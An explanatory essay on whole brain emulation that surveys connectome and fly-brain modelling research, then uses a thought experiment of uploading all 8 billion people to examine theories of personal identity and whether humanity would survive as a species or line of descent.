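# Survival of Existing People and Survival of Humanity in a Future of Emulated Minds

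## Brain emulation and the two questions about survival

Whole brain emulation means running a model of a particular scanned brain on a computer, in enough detail to reproduce how that brain works. "Emulation" also refers to the resulting mind, or apparent mind. Uploading is the process of creating an emulation from a living human. Nobody has uploaded a human being, and researchers in the field expect that to take decades. Philosophers discuss uploading anyway because it gives a definite form to the old question of whether a person could outlive their body, and to the newer question of whether humanity could survive after all human bodies are gone.

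*State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes emulation from simulation, following Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom (2008). A simulation matches a system's outputs by any means, while an emulation matches them by carrying out the same internal causal processes, at some chosen level of biological detail. The report's example of a simulation is a language model trained on somebody's diary. It may write convincingly in the diarist's style, but if asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, it will most likely make one up. An emulation of the diarist would either retrieve the memory or report that there was none.

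### From a brain to a running model

Emulation starts with preserving and scanning the brain. Researchers fix the brain chemically, remove it from the skull and cut it into sections, often only tens of nanometres thick (a nanometre is a millionth of a millimetre). They image each section with an electron microscope, which resolves single synapses, the contacts where one nerve cell passes signals to another. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that one human brain scanned at a resolution of 10 nanometres would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes of storage (a zettabyte is a thousand billion gigabytes).

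In the next step, reconstruction, software aligns the images and traces every nerve cell, or neuron, from section to section. People then check the tracing, since the software sometimes fuses two neurons into one or loses a branch halfway. The result is a connectome, a wiring diagram of the neurons and the synapses between them. Checking has been by far the most expensive part. According to Asimov Press' *Building Brains on a Computer*, the Wellcome Trust, a British research charity, estimated in 2023 that imaging a whole mouse brain would cost $200–300 million and human proofreading $7–21 billion. The essay, written by a contributor to the 2025 report, suggests that better tracing software and new ways of enlarging and labelling the tissue could now produce the full mouse map in about five years for $100 million.

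A connectome records how many contacts join two neurons, but not how strong a signal passes at each contact, how long the signal takes or how learning changes it. Modellers have to supply the rest before a connectome can compute anything. A model of the fruit fly brain that Philip Shiu and colleagues published in 2024 illustrates how much they supply. *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (Mineault 2026) examines this model for general readers. Every neuron in the model accumulates incoming current, some of which leaks away, and fires when it reaches a threshold. All the neurons share the same threshold and timing. A connection of *n* synapses has strength *k* × *n*, with a minus sign if it is inhibitory. The team found *k*, a single number for the entire brain, by trial and error.

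Although this model is crude, it yields predictions. *Можно ли запустить мозг по карте его связей?* (2026), in the Russian science newspaper Троицкий вариант — Наука, describes one of them. When the modellers feed current into the neurons that detect sugar, activity spreads through the network and after a few steps reaches MN9, a motor neuron that extends the proboscis, as a living fly does when it touches something sweet. The model also identifies the neurons in between. When the team used light to switch on such neurons in living flies, some of the predictions held and others failed.

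Modellers can do better with recordings of the brain's activity, because they can tune the model until it reproduces what the neurons did. The full procedure therefore begins while the animal is alive, since the later scan cannot record activity. Finally, they run the model in a robotic or virtual body, feed it sights and sounds, and compare its behaviour with the original animal's. Nobody knows how much biology a faithful model must include. Hormones, non-neuronal cells and the chemicals that adjust whole circuits at once may all matter, and Zanichelli and colleagues treat this as a question only experiments can settle. They call a model "whole brain" if it includes at least 90% of the neurons.

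Most proposals destroy the brain because no known method can read its wiring from outside. MRI scans can track activity across a living brain but cannot pick out single neurons. Electrodes can, but they reach very small volumes, and in humans doctors place them only in clinical settings. Fixed tissue is far easier to image because it doesn't move and a laboratory can go on imaging it for years. In *Mind Uploading*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2014) describes two other routes, both hypothetical. In gradual uploading, tiny devices attach to neurons one at a time, learn how each behaves and replace it, until no biological neurons remain. In nondestructive uploading, a scanner captures everything and leaves the brain intact. Chalmers saw no prospect of such a scanner in the near future.

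Living brains do allow a looser kind of model, called a digital twin, which researchers keep updating with measurements of one person's brain. In a review described in The Brighter Side of News' *Creating a digital copy of the human brain faces a bigger problem*, Ruohan Zhang of the University of Warwick and colleagues expect such twins to combine detailed maps of small regions with statistical estimates and MRI. Most of the fine wiring in such a model would then be an estimate, whereas an emulation needs the person's actual wiring. Stanford researchers have announced plans for a digital twin of the human brain but have yet to collect the data for it, The Transmitter's *Stanford initiative aims to build digital twin of human* (2026) reports.

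No human emulation exists, and nobody has demonstrated a faithful emulation of any animal. The roundworm *C. elegans*, with 302 neurons, has several complete connectomes, and models of it reproduce a few basic behaviours. For the fruit fly, a 2024 map of the female brain covers 139,255 neurons. Two maps published in 2026 add the nerve cord, the fly's counterpart of a spinal cord. SciTechDaily's *Scientists Mapped Every Neuron in a Fruit Fly* describes the first, published in June. The second, published in September, is of a male and has over 166,000 neurons, according to Live Science's *New map of a male fly central nervous system*. Google Research's *A connectomics milestone* calls it the largest brain map to date. In March 2026 the startup Eon Systems announced that it had uploaded a fly. It had used Shiu's model to control a virtual body but had not released the part that joins the two,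 according to The Decoder's *Startup claims first full brain emulation of a fruit fly*. Mineault answers such claims with "we have not uploaded flies". In larval zebrafish, researchers have scanned whole brains and were still checking the tracing in 2025. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) recorded electrical activity from neurons throughout the brain in *Voltage imaging of neurons distributed across entire brains of larval zebrafish*. A simulation of nearly ten million mouse neurons ran on a Japanese supercomputer in 2025, but its builders drew on general databases, according to SciTechDaily's *Scientists Built a Digital Mouse Brain and It’s Wildly Realistic*, so it does not model any particular mouse. *Functional connectomics spanning multiple areas of mouse visual cortex* covers a far smaller part of the brain, combining wiring and activity for about one cubic millimetre. The largest human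 sample mapped at this resolution is also about a cubic millimetre, or 0.00007% of a brain, and Zanichelli and colleagues count only 104 fully checked neurons in it.

The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* puts human brain emulation a few decades away, and the Asimov Press essay gives a similar estimate. The two estimates are hardly independent, since a scientist from the institute also co-wrote the 2025 report.

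### The reference case

The questions about survival do not depend on the date, and they are easier to discuss using one fixed scenario. In this reference case, clinics destructively scan all 8 billion living humans within ten years, or about 2.2 million people a day. Each person's scan produces one emulation, and no biological humans remain. The emulations continue human culture and raise new minds.

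It is a thought experiment, and each condition excludes a complication. Each person yields one emulation because several would raise the question of which, if any, was the original. The scan destroys the brain so that nobody can point to a surviving body and claim that it is the real person. Everyone is scanned because otherwise humanity would survive in the ordinary way, through the people who declined. New minds are included so that the scenario has a future beyond the first 8 billion. The technology also has to work, meaning that each emulation seems to remember the person's life, takes up their unfinished business and answers to their name. The scenario leaves open whether people went to the clinics willingly, which matters a great deal to the morality of the case but much less to who survives.

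Two questions arise about it. Do the 8 billion people survive? And does humanity survive?

The first question is whether the particular people who were alive before uploading continue to exist. When a schoolteacher is uploaded, either she survives, now running on a computer, or she died during the procedure and something else has her memories, though some philosophers would reject so sharp a choice. The second question is whether humanity as a whole survives, whichever individuals belong to it. Humanity has outlived everyone who was alive in 1850, so its survival cannot simply be the survival of its present members. What its survival does require depends on whether "humanity" means a biological species, a line of descent, a culture or a kind of mind, and people who use the word seldom say which they mean.

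### The same thing, or one exactly like it

The answers to both questions depend on which sense of "same" we mean. Suppose a child leaves a toy rabbit on a bus, and her parents secretly buy another from the same shop, then wear down its fur and sew its left ear on crooked to match. If they do it well enough, the new rabbit will be exactly like the old one, which is still on the bus. Philosophers would say that the two rabbits are qualitatively identical (exactly alike) but not numerically identical (one and the same thing). If the first rabbit had come home soaked and missing an eye, it would have looked different but still been numerically identical to the rabbit she lost.

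Chalmers makes the point about people by imagining a twin who matches him molecule for molecule and thinks and feels exactly as he does. Chalmers would survive if somebody killed the twin, but he would die if somebody killed him and spared the twin, though he allows that the twin's survival might be some consolation. So even a perfect likeness is not enough to make someone the same person.

An emulation is less like its original than the twin is, because it shares the brain's organisation but none of its material. A flawless scan and a flawless model would guarantee the shared organisation. Whether they would also guarantee numerical identity depends on what makes a person at one time the same person as someone later, and theories of personal identity disagree about that. A similar question arises for humanity. If engineers built a population that resembled ours in every respect, we could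 still ask whether our humanity had continued or another had begun in its place.

### Whether the outcome is good, and whether anyone is conscious

Whether the reference case would be good is a third question, separate from the two about survival. All 8 billion people might survive uploading and then spend centuries in misery. Or they might all die and be replaced by emulations that lead long and happy lives, which some moral views would count as a good outcome and others as a catastrophe.

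A fourth question is whether the emulations are conscious, meaning whether there is anything it is like to be one. Chalmers distinguishes biological theorists, who hold that only living tissue can be conscious, from functionalists, who hold that consciousness depends on causal organisation and not on material. On the functionalist view, a computer with the right organisation would be conscious too.

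Chalmers sides with the functionalists, and his main argument is a thought experiment about gradual replacement. Suppose surgeons replace a woman's neurons one by one with electronic parts that respond to every input exactly as the neurons did. Her behaviour never changes, and she goes on saying that she is conscious. Her experience must then vanish suddenly, fade gradually, or stay. If it vanished suddenly, replacing a single neuron, or part of one, would have ended a full inner life. If it faded, she would at some stage have lost, say, all experience of colour while sincerely insisting that the sunset looked as red as ever. Chalmers finds both very hard to believe and concludes that her experience would stay even after every neuron had been replaced.

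An opponent can dispute two of the argument's assumptions. The first is that a computer can reproduce everything relevant that a neuron does, which Chalmers grants is a substantive claim. The second is that nobody could be so badly wrong about their own experience. Chalmers considers such an error implausible but not impossible, and a biological theorist may simply accept that it would happen, strange as it is.

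No instrument can settle whether an emulation is conscious, and researchers already disagree about the virtual fly. Phonandroid's *Le cerveau d'une mouche a-t-il vraiment été transféré dans un ordinateur ?* (2026) reports that Eon's chief executive, Michael Andregg, says the company's fly is conscious in a limited way. Mineault denies that virtual fly brains are conscious. Better engineering would not end the dispute, because an emulation that worked perfectly would behave the same way whether or not it was conscious.

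Whether the emulations are conscious matters to each of the other questions. If they are not, then on Chalmers's view the people who went to the clinics arguably no longer exist, or exist only in a "zombified" sense. If they are, the schoolteacher still may not have survived, because her emulation might be a different conscious person. Whether humanity would survive without consciousness depends on what "humanity" means. Anyone who takes it to be a kind of conscious mind would have to say that it had ended, while someone who identifies it with languages, laws and music might say that it continued, even though no one experienced them. Consciousness also bears on whether the outcome is good, because a world without it would contain no pleasure or suffering and, on many views of value, little or nothing of worth.

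## Whether a person survives uploading

On what Chalmers calls the optimistic view of uploading, the schoolteacher and her emulation are the same person, while on the pessimistic view the emulation is someone else and the clinic killed her. We assume from here on that the emulation is conscious, so which view is right depends on what a person needs to go on existing.

The clinics use the same procedure on everyone, so if the schoolteacher survives, nearly all of the 8 billion do too, and if the procedure itself kills her, it also kills everyone else.

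### The same animal, brain or stream of consciousness

Animalism is the view that each of us is a living human organism and lasts only as long as that organism does. In *An Argument for Animalism*, Eric Olson (2003) calls the view deeply unpopular but defends it from premises that most people would grant. A human animal is sitting in your chair, and it is thinking, since it has a working human brain. You are the only thing thinking in your chair, so you are that animal. Anyone who rejects this conclusion must either deny that human animals think or accept that two thinkers share the chair, one of whom wrongly believes that it is you.

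An organism survives through breathing, circulation and metabolism, and the scan permanently stops all of these. For an animalist, the schoolteacher therefore dies in the clinic, however faithful her emulation is. Olson (2022), in *The Metaphysics of Transhumanism*, questions whether transferring information could move a human being to a computer. Information can be transferred without moving the object that carries it, as when someone reads a letter aloud over the telephone.

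Critics of animalism usually object with a transplant case. Suppose surgeons move the schoolteacher's cerebrum, the part of the brain that does her thinking and remembering, into another body, while her old body goes on breathing. Most people feel that she has gone with the cerebrum. Animalism implies that she is the breathing body, and that the woman who wakes up with her memories is mistaken about who she is. Olson accepts this. Those who can't often hold instead that a person lasts as long as enough of her living brain does. This view agrees with most people about the transplant, but it still implies that the schoolteacher doesn't survive uploading, because the clinic cuts her brain into slices.

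Other philosophers tie survival to consciousness. On the strictest version, the schoolteacher survives only while her stream of experience is unbroken. The clinic's chemicals end that stream, and whatever the emulation experiences begins later, so she dies. But on this version she would also have died under her last general anaesthetic. Barry Dainton, in *The Phenomenal Self* (2008), requires only an unbroken capacity for consciousness, which a patient under anaesthetic keeps. A brain in slices has no such capacity, so she dies on this looser version too. On both versions, she would survive if the clinic instead replaced her neurons one at a time while she was awake.

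### Psychological continuity

Psychological theories allow the schoolteacher to survive without her brain. John Locke proposed in the seventeenth century that a person has existed only as far back as she can remember. This is too strict, because at eighty she may have forgotten her first day at school and still be the person who was there. Later theorists instead require a chain of overlapping memories. If at eighty she remembers being forty, and at forty she remembered being six, then on their view she is the same person she was at six, even if she no longer remembers being that age.

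The philosopher Derek Parfit gave the most influential modern account in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A direct psychological connection holds when, for example, someone remembers an earlier experience, carries out an earlier intention or keeps a belief. Psychological connectedness comes in degrees, depending on how many of these connections hold. It is strong when at least half as many hold from one day to the next as in almost any actual person's life. Psychological continuity consists of overlapping chains of strong connectedness. Relation R is psychological connectedness, psychological continuity or both, with the right kind of cause.

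The schoolteacher's case depends on that last phrase. Her memories normally last from one day to the next because her brain does. If only this normal cause is the right kind, her emulation does not stand in Relation R to her, and she has died, as the brain theorist also concludes. Parfit also considered allowing any reliable cause, or any cause at all, and he favoured the last because he thought that what we care about is the effect. Scanning in the reference case always works, so on either of these wider readings she has what psychological theories require for survival. Survival remains doubtful for a few of the 8 billion people. A newborn has hardly any memories or intentions from which a chain could start, and someone in the last stage of dementia has few left. But psychological theorists also have trouble explaining how such people survive an ordinary night's sleep.

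Parfit's best-known examples involve a teletransporter. In one, he imagines pressing a button on Earth, after which a scanner destroys his body while recording the state of every cell. A machine on Mars receives the record by radio and builds an exact copy out of new matter. The man who steps out on Mars remembers pressing the button. Some people think Parfit has travelled to Mars, while others think he has died and a replica has his memories. Unlike an upload, the copy is flesh and blood, but Walker (2011) argues in *Personal Identity and Uploading* that the identity problems uploading raises are no harder than those raised by such bodily transfers.

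In the branch-line case, a newer scanner leaves Parfit's body intact on Earth. He talks to his replica on Mars, and then learns that the scanner has damaged his heart and that he has only a few days to live. The replica promises to look after Parfit's family and finish his book. Few of us would find much comfort in this. Parfit argues that we should, because nearly all of his mental life will continue in the replica. He thinks dying this way is about as good as ordinary survival.

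### One brain, two emulations

Branching occurs when one person's mental life continues in two people at once. *The Personal Identity Dilemma for Transhumanism* (Weir 2024) compares two procedures, one in which a clinic transfers your mind to Computer 1 and one in which it transfers your mind to both Computer 1 and Computer 2. If psychological continuity is enough for identity, you survive the single upload as the emulation on Computer 1. But after the double upload, you can't be both emulations. Identity is transitive (if *a* = *b* and *b* = *c*, then *a* = *c*), so if both were you, they would be each other. They aren't, since someone could switch off one while the other kept running. Nor can you be just one of them, because they have equal claims to be you. It seems to follow that you are neither.

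Parfit therefore adds a uniqueness condition, U, to personal identity. A later person is you only if she, and nobody else, stands in Relation R to you, which he writes as PI = R + U. Your survival can then depend on what happens on another machine. Suppose the clinics mistakenly start two emulations of everyone instead of one. On this theory, the number of survivors falls from 8 billion to zero, although each emulation wakes up exactly as it would have otherwise.

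Relation R doesn't have this difficulty, because one person can stand in that relation to two others, just as a woman can be the mother of two different girls. Chains of memory and intention connect the schoolteacher to each emulation, but they needn't connect the emulations to each other. Practical Ethics, an Oxford blog, draws a parallel with very early embryos, about 1 in 200 of which split into identical twins. Neither twin is numerically identical to the embryo, and there is no simple answer to whether the embryo survived.

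Parfit concludes from such cases that identity is not what matters. If waking up on Computer 1 would be as good as ordinary survival, a second emulation on Computer 2 cannot make it as bad as death. He asks, "How can a double success be a failure?" The second emulation ends identity but leaves Relation R intact, so Relation R must be what made the single upload worth having.

Some philosophers would rather keep identity and count people differently. David Lewis held that there were two people from the start, who shared one body and mind until the copying separated them. Goldwater (2021), in *Uploads, Faxes, and You*, argues that uploading is possible only if a mind is an abstract object, which could have many instances, as a book has many copies. He adds that the leading theories of identity rule this out because they treat a mind as a particular thing.

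### Chalmers's arguments against and for survival

Chalmers leans towards optimism but says he would hesitate before a destructive upload, and he offers an argument for each side. The pessimist's argument starts by supposing that a scanner uploads a man called Dave and leaves his brain intact. The result is two conscious beings, BioDave in the old body and DigiDave on the computer. BioDave seems entitled to Dave's house and friends, and the natural explanation is that he is Dave.

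1. When the scan spares the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.
2. If DigiDave is not Dave when the scan spares the brain, he is not Dave when the scan destroys it.
3. So when the scan destroys the brain, DigiDave is not Dave.

The second premise rests on the thought that killing BioDave cannot turn somebody else into Dave. Closest-continuer theorists deny this because they hold that a person survives as whichever later being continues him most closely, so DigiDave can be Dave once BioDave is dead. Their view again makes who somebody is depend on outside events.

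Chalmers thinks an optimist does better to treat the copying as fission, a split in which Dave survives as both BioDave and DigiDave but is identical to neither. The first premise is then true as a statement about identity, but it does not show that Dave failed to survive as DigiDave, and it is false if restated in terms of survival. Chalmers admits the awkward consequence that DigiDave may then have as good a claim to the house as BioDave.

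In the optimist's gradual replacement argument, surgeons replace another 1% of Dave's brain every month with circuits that do the same work. Let Daveₙ be the person after *n* months, so Dave₀ is the original.

1. For every *n* from 0 to 99, Daveₙ₊₁ is the same person as Daveₙ.
2. If so, Dave₁₀₀ is the same person as Dave.
3. So Dave₁₀₀, who has no biological brain left, is Dave.

The second premise follows from the transitivity of identity. Anyone who denies the first must say that at some stage a small replacement kills the person. But surgeons could replace as little as one neuron at a time, and neurons die in everyone's head without anyone thinking that the person has died.

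Weir objects that the safety of early steps does not show that later ones are safe. He thinks he could survive having 1% of his brain replaced by a Lego brick, but not having all of it replaced by Lego. Chalmers's circuits, unlike Lego, preserve the brain's function, but Weir answers that treating this difference as decisive assumes what is in dispute, that preserving function preserves the person. The objection seems only partly fair. We can explain the death in the Lego case, because at some stage the brain stops working. With the circuits the brain keeps working, so a pessimist still has to explain when and why Dave ceases to exist. The best available answer is that he does so gradually. Chalmers allows for this, but asks why the ordinary replacement of matter in our brains would not do the same to all of us.

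He also argues from consciousness. If Dave stays awake throughout, replacing one neuron never interrupts his experience, so a single stream of consciousness runs from beginning to end, and a single stream means a single person. Weir reports an objection by Joseph Corabi and Susan Schneider that experience might continue at every moment and still change owners, with Dave having the early experiences and a new person having the later ones.

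Even if Dave survives gradual replacement, the schoolteacher's clinic works differently, so Chalmers needs a further argument.

1. Dave survives gradual uploading.
2. If he survives gradual uploading, he survives instant uploading, which replaces the whole brain at once.
3. So he survives instant uploading.

To support the second premise, Chalmers imagines speeding the process up from years to hours, then to minutes and seconds. No step seems to make a difference in principle. He thinks the pessimist's best reply is that the intermediate systems matter. In gradual uploading, each new part joins a running brain and works alongside the old parts, a stage that instant uploading lacks. Similarly, if a crew replaces a ship's planks over several years, we say it is still the same ship, but a duplicate built from scratch is arguably a new one.

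This reply is even stronger in the reference case, where the clinic fixes and slices the brain and someone starts the emulation later. Old and new parts never work together, and for a while only tissue and data exist. An optimist can compare this interval to a coma, as Chalmers does when he discusses reviving preserved brains. But a coma patient's brain is still in one piece, so the comparison is unlikely to persuade anyone who thinks physical continuity matters. Chalmers himself is reasonably confident that a person survives only when the uploading is gradual.

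### Wanting to survive and being able to

Transhumanists hope to use technology to overcome human limitations, including death, and many hope to do it by uploading. In a 2024 paper in *Philosophy*, Weir argues that their reasons for wanting to do so conflict with their reasons for thinking it possible.

He relies on Parfit's distinction between two views of identity. On the nonreductive view, the question of whether a future person is you always has a definite answer, which depends on a further fact beyond all the facts about bodies and minds. This view appears to require something like an indivisible soul. On the reductive view, being you consists only in physical or psychological continuities. These come in degrees, so in some cases the only answer may be a decision about how much continuity to require.

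Transhumanists want to become posthuman to escape death and enjoy what follows. Nick Bostrom's "Letter from Utopia", for example, is a plea from "Your Possible Future Self". This plea assumes that your own survival matters enormously, but if Parfit is right, it matters that much only on the nonreductive view. Yet transhumanists rely on the reductive view to argue that an upload would be the same person. Ray Kurzweil describes himself as "principally a pattern that persists in time", and a computer could presumably preserve a pattern. But if people are only patterns, Parfit's arguments suggest that they should care much less about surviving. Weir calls this reliance on both views a kind of bait-and-switch.

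A transhumanist could hold the nonreductive view consistently. Survival would then matter as much as anyone could want, but nobody could tell whether a person had survived uploading. Some transhumanists expect a superintelligent AI to work out the answer. Weir replies that more computing power would not help without data on when souls come and go.

The alternative is to keep the reductive view and explain why survival still matters. Ernest Sosa imagines someone who loves cubes and learns that they are simply six-sided solids with square faces, which had never interested her. He says she should start valuing such solids rather than stop loving cubes. Likewise, if survival turns out to be continuity, we should value continuity. Weir counters with a person who treasures amethyst because she believes it prevents drunkenness. When she learns it is ordinary violet quartz, she may reasonably lose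 interest. Weir thinks people who took survival for something deeper than continuity are in her position.

But she wanted the stone for its magical power, whereas people probably don't want to survive for the sake of a further fact. The schoolteacher wants to see her daughter grow up. She may never have wondered whether a soul or a set of continuities carries her from one day to the next, and learning that it was the latter need not change what she wants. If the reductive view is true, it also applies to everyone's ordinary survival, so even her waking up tomorrow in her own bed would consist only in continuities. If that is still worth wanting, then so is an emulation that preserves whichever continuities matter. If it isn't, transhumanists who want to survive by uploading are no more mistaken than people who take medicine to stay alive.

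Weir also argues that people who value the continuities have reason to keep them strong, and that the godlike intelligence some transhumanists look forward to would weaken them. The reply above does not answer this point. The emulations in the reference case start out much like the people who went to the clinics, so the point applies mainly to changes they might later make to themselves.

### What philosophers answer

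A 2020 survey of professional philosophers included the item "Mind uploading (brain replaced by digital emulation): survival or death?" According to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 1,016 people answered it. Of these, 27.46% accepted or leaned towards survival, 54.23% accepted or leaned towards death, and 18.80% gave some other answer. Another 99 skipped the question or said they did not know enough to answer.

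Bourget and Chalmers invited 7,685 philosophers, mostly in English-speaking countries, to take the survey reported in *Philosophers on Philosophy* (2023), and 1,785 completed it. Each additional question, including the one on uploading, went to a random sixth of these respondents, or about 300 people. The others could choose to answer the uploading question too, and most of the answers came from these volunteers. Bourget and Chalmers warn that the volunteers were not a random sample even of those who took the survey.

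The wording also leaves open whether the emulation is conscious. A philosopher who believes that no computer could be conscious would probably answer "death" whatever her theory of identity. Responses about the teletransporter, which produces a living body, suggest that such doubts affected the answers on uploading. In the PhilPapers survey, 35% called teletransportation survival and 40% called it death, while the figure for death was 14 percentage points higher for uploading. In addition, 44% accepted or leaned towards a psychological view of identity, many more than thought uploading was survival. In the 2009 edition of the survey, which did not ask about uploading, answers on teletransportation closely followed theories of identity. According to Chalmers, 67% of those who held a psychological view called it survival and 22% called it death, compared with 12% and 70% of those who held a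 biological view.

### Counting the survivors

A reductionist may deny that there is a fact to discover about how many people survive uploading. On this view, once we know that the clinic destroyed the schoolteacher's brain, that the emulation has her memories and that the scan put them there, we know everything about what happened to her. We can still decide whether to call it survival, just as we can decide whether to say that a conquered nation still exists, but we would learn nothing more by deciding.

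Bamford and Danaher (2017) argue in *Transfer of Personality to a Synthetic Human* that identity is largely a social construct, which depends on a person's relations with others and on what people collectively believe. Their model is the Dalai Lama, whom Tibetan Buddhists recognise in each new incarnation. One of them goes further and denies that there is any objective truth about identity beyond such beliefs. In the reference case, the schoolteacher's colleagues and relatives are also emulations, and they have a strong reason to recognise her because they hope she will recognise them. So on this account nearly everyone probably survives. An animalist would not be persuaded, because 8 billion emulations would believe they had survived even if nobody had.

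On most theories that give a number of survivors, either everyone survives uploading or no one does. If 8 billion people upload, someone who is unsure which theory is right and thinks there is a one-in-four chance that uploading preserves a person should expect 2 billion survivors on average, though on these theories the actual number would be 8 billion or zero. Surgeons can calculate the success rate of a dangerous operation from how many patients live. Uploading would provide no such record, because every emulation would report success whether or not the original person had survived.

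| Theory | What survival requires | Survivors among the 8 billion |
|---|---|---|
| Animalism | The same living organism | 0 |
| Same brain | Enough of the same living brain | 0 |
| Unbroken consciousness | A continuous stream of experience, or a continuous capacity for it | 0, though gradual replacement might have saved everyone |
| Psychological continuity, normal cause | Chains of memory, intention and character carried by the same brain | 0 |
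| Psychological continuity, any reliable cause | The same chains, without branching | About 8 billion, or 0 if each scan had produced two emulations |
| Closest continuer | Being the later individual most closely related to the original | 8 billion, because no original body remains to compete |
| Parfit on what matters | Relation R, with or without identity | About 8 billion have what matters in survival |
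| Nonreductive view | A further fact, such as the same soul | Unknown, and no known test would reveal it |
| Social construction | Recognition and continuing relationships | Probably about 8 billion |
| No further fact to find | Nothing beyond the continuities already described | No number to discover; the count depends on how we choose to use "survive" |

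## Humanity as a species and as a line of descent

Humanity might survive uploading even if the 8 billion people in the reference case did not. Whether it would can be judged by either of two biological meanings of "humanity". The word can mean the species *Homo sapiens*, or it can mean a line of descent, the chain of parents and offspring that began long before the species and may continue after it. So far nobody has needed to choose between these meanings, because every human child belongs to both the species and the line.

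### Emulations and *Homo sapiens*

Biologists offer more than twenty definitions of a species, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Species*. Under the interbreeding concept, a species is a group of organisms that can breed with one another and produce fertile offspring. A Norwegian and a Peruvian belong to the same species because they could have fertile children. Not every member has to be fertile. A six-year-old and his great-grandmother are human because they belong to a population that interbreeds.

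Emulations do not belong to such a population. They have no eggs, sperm or genomes, because the clinics copied the wiring of each brain but not the DNA in its cells, so an emulated couple could not conceive a child. In *The Age of Em*, a forecast of a society dominated by emulations, the economist Robin Hanson (2016) expects them to reproduce by exact copying. Under the interbreeding concept, *Homo sapiens* is therefore extinct once the clinics have finished.

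Under the biological species concept, which groups organisms by whether they can interbreed, asexual organisms form no species. This is a well-known drawback, since most reproduction on Earth is asexual. But rejecting the concept for that reason would at most allow emulations to form a species of their own. The ecological concept, which groups organisms by niche, would be very unlikely to put them in our species, because Hanson's emulations run on computer hardware in a few dense cities, where the cooling water may come out nearly boiling. The phylogenetic concept, which groups organisms by a unique shared ancestry, is more likely to include them, but only if they descend from us.

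A species can also end without dying out. Suppose the snails in a lake develop thicker shells over half a million years, until palaeontologists give the later ones a new name. The original species no longer exists, but its line of descent continues. Biologists call this pseudoextinction. Because the change is gradual, no generation clearly marks the end of one species and the start of the next.

It would be odd to dread our descendants becoming a new species. In *Artificial Intelligence, Personal Ontology, and Existential Risks*, Sauchelli quotes the philosopher Hilary Greaves, who sees no cause for concern in the mere fact that our successors might evolve into a distinct species. Sauchelli imagines that environmental damage changes our successors so much that biologists rightly classify them as a new species, though they still speak some of our languages and improve on our technology. Few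 of us would say that we had gone extinct in that case.

In the reference case, the change takes ten years, and the last biological humans leave no biological offspring. If emulations nevertheless descend from us, *Homo sapiens* has undergone something like pseudoextinction. If they don't, it has died out as the dodo did, and something else has taken over its affairs. The roboticist Hans Moravec left a similar choice open in *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994). He wrote that once robots can reason like people, humanity will have either produced a worthy successor or transformed itself, "depending on your point of view".

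Suppose instead that half the population refuses to upload. Some philosophers and biologists hold that when a line of descent splits, the old species ends and two new ones begin. By this rule, if emulations were a daughter species, *Homo sapiens* would have ended even though 4 billion people went on living as before. That seems a good reason to distrust the rule. Devitt (2018), in *Individual Essentialism in Biology*, questions an argument by the philosopher Joseph LaPorte that relies on this rule.

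### Species as historical individuals

In 1974 the biologist Michael Ghiselin proposed that a species is an individual, meaning a particular thing with a beginning, an end and a location, like a single oak tree. We tend to think of *Homo sapiens* instead as a class, like gold, which includes anything with the right atomic structure, wherever and whenever it exists. The philosopher David Hull developed Ghiselin's idea in *A Matter of Individuality* (1978).

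Hull argues from natural selection that the generations of a species must form an unbroken series in space and time, which the members of a class need not do. Selection can make a rare trait common only if parents pass it on to their offspring, generation after generation, and passing it on requires a causal connection. Since species are what evolve in this way, their generations must be connected.

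On this thesis, organisms belong to the same species because of shared ancestry, not resemblance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy compares a species to a family. A boy's best friend may look exactly like him and still not be his brother. Similarly, creatures just like us that evolved on another planet would not be human, but someone born unable to reason or speak is fully human because she has human parents. Okasha explains in *Darwinian Metaphysics* that the thesis makes Bill Clinton a part of *Homo sapiens*, much as his hand is a part of him, rather than an example of a kind.

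The main argument against defining species by their traits is that mutation can remove any trait, and that distantly related species can evolve the same one, as primates and pandas both evolved opposable thumbs. Some accounts still define species partly by traits. Richard Boyd, for instance, treats a species as a cluster of traits that usually occur together because mechanisms such as interbreeding keep them together. On his account no single trait is essential, but similarity still counts for more than ancestry.

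Ghiselin and Hull's thesis seems to support counting emulations as members of our species, since lacking a body no longer excludes them automatically. But ancestry alone can't be enough for membership, or we would be the same species as the fish we descend from. Biologists have to divide a line of descent somewhere, for instance where a population stops interbreeding with the rest or comes under different selection pressures. Uploading causes both changes at once. So even if emulations descend from humans, it is most natural to count them as a new species, and humanity survives in them only as a line of descent.

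### Rebuilding people after a thousand years

In an Econlib discussion of Hanson's book (2016), a commenter doubted that people could go extinct once emulations existed. The emulations could keep everyone's genome on file and, a thousand years later, synthesise the DNA, put it into artificial egg cells and raise a generation of human children. The commenter argued that this would be much easier than scanning a brain.

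If a species is a class, *Homo sapiens* has come back, just as gold would still be gold if every atom of it vanished and new atoms formed a thousand years later. The interbreeding concept gives the same result, because the children could have interbred with us. But Ghiselin holds that if a species is an individual, it can no more return than a dead organism can. The children then belong to a new species exactly like the old one. TalkOrigins' *Evolution and Philosophy* likewise concludes from this thesis that if all humans died next year, humans could never arise again.

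Slater and Clatterbuck, in *A Pragmatic Approach to the Possibility of De-Extinction*, discuss plans to revive the woolly mammoth and doubt that the thesis that species are individuals rules out a return. A watch is an individual, yet a watchmaker can take it apart and put it together again. They also take up the philosopher Crane's reply to Hull. Species must be able to evolve, and evolving requires an unbroken series of generations, but it doesn't follow that every species is always unbroken, just as a car that can run on petrol doesn't always have petrol in the tank.

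In their most persuasive case, a disease kills every potato plant and someone grows new ones from seed a thousand years later. Hardly anyone would deny that the new plants were potatoes. Something similar has happened on a smaller scale. In 2012, researchers reported growing fertile plants of *Silene stenophylla*, a small flowering plant, from fruit tissue that had lain in the Siberian permafrost for 30,000 years.

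A seed, however, contains a living embryo, while the emulations have only a file. If they had kept frozen human embryos, the case would be just like that of the potatoes, and the length of the gap would hardly matter. With a file, the answer depends on whether copying from a record can count as reproduction. The children do at least have a causal connection to us, because their genomes were copied from a record of ours. Hull gives an example without such a connection. He imagines wild turkeys giving rise, by chance, to a bird genetically identical to the dodo, and says that it would be a new species because it had no dodo ancestors.

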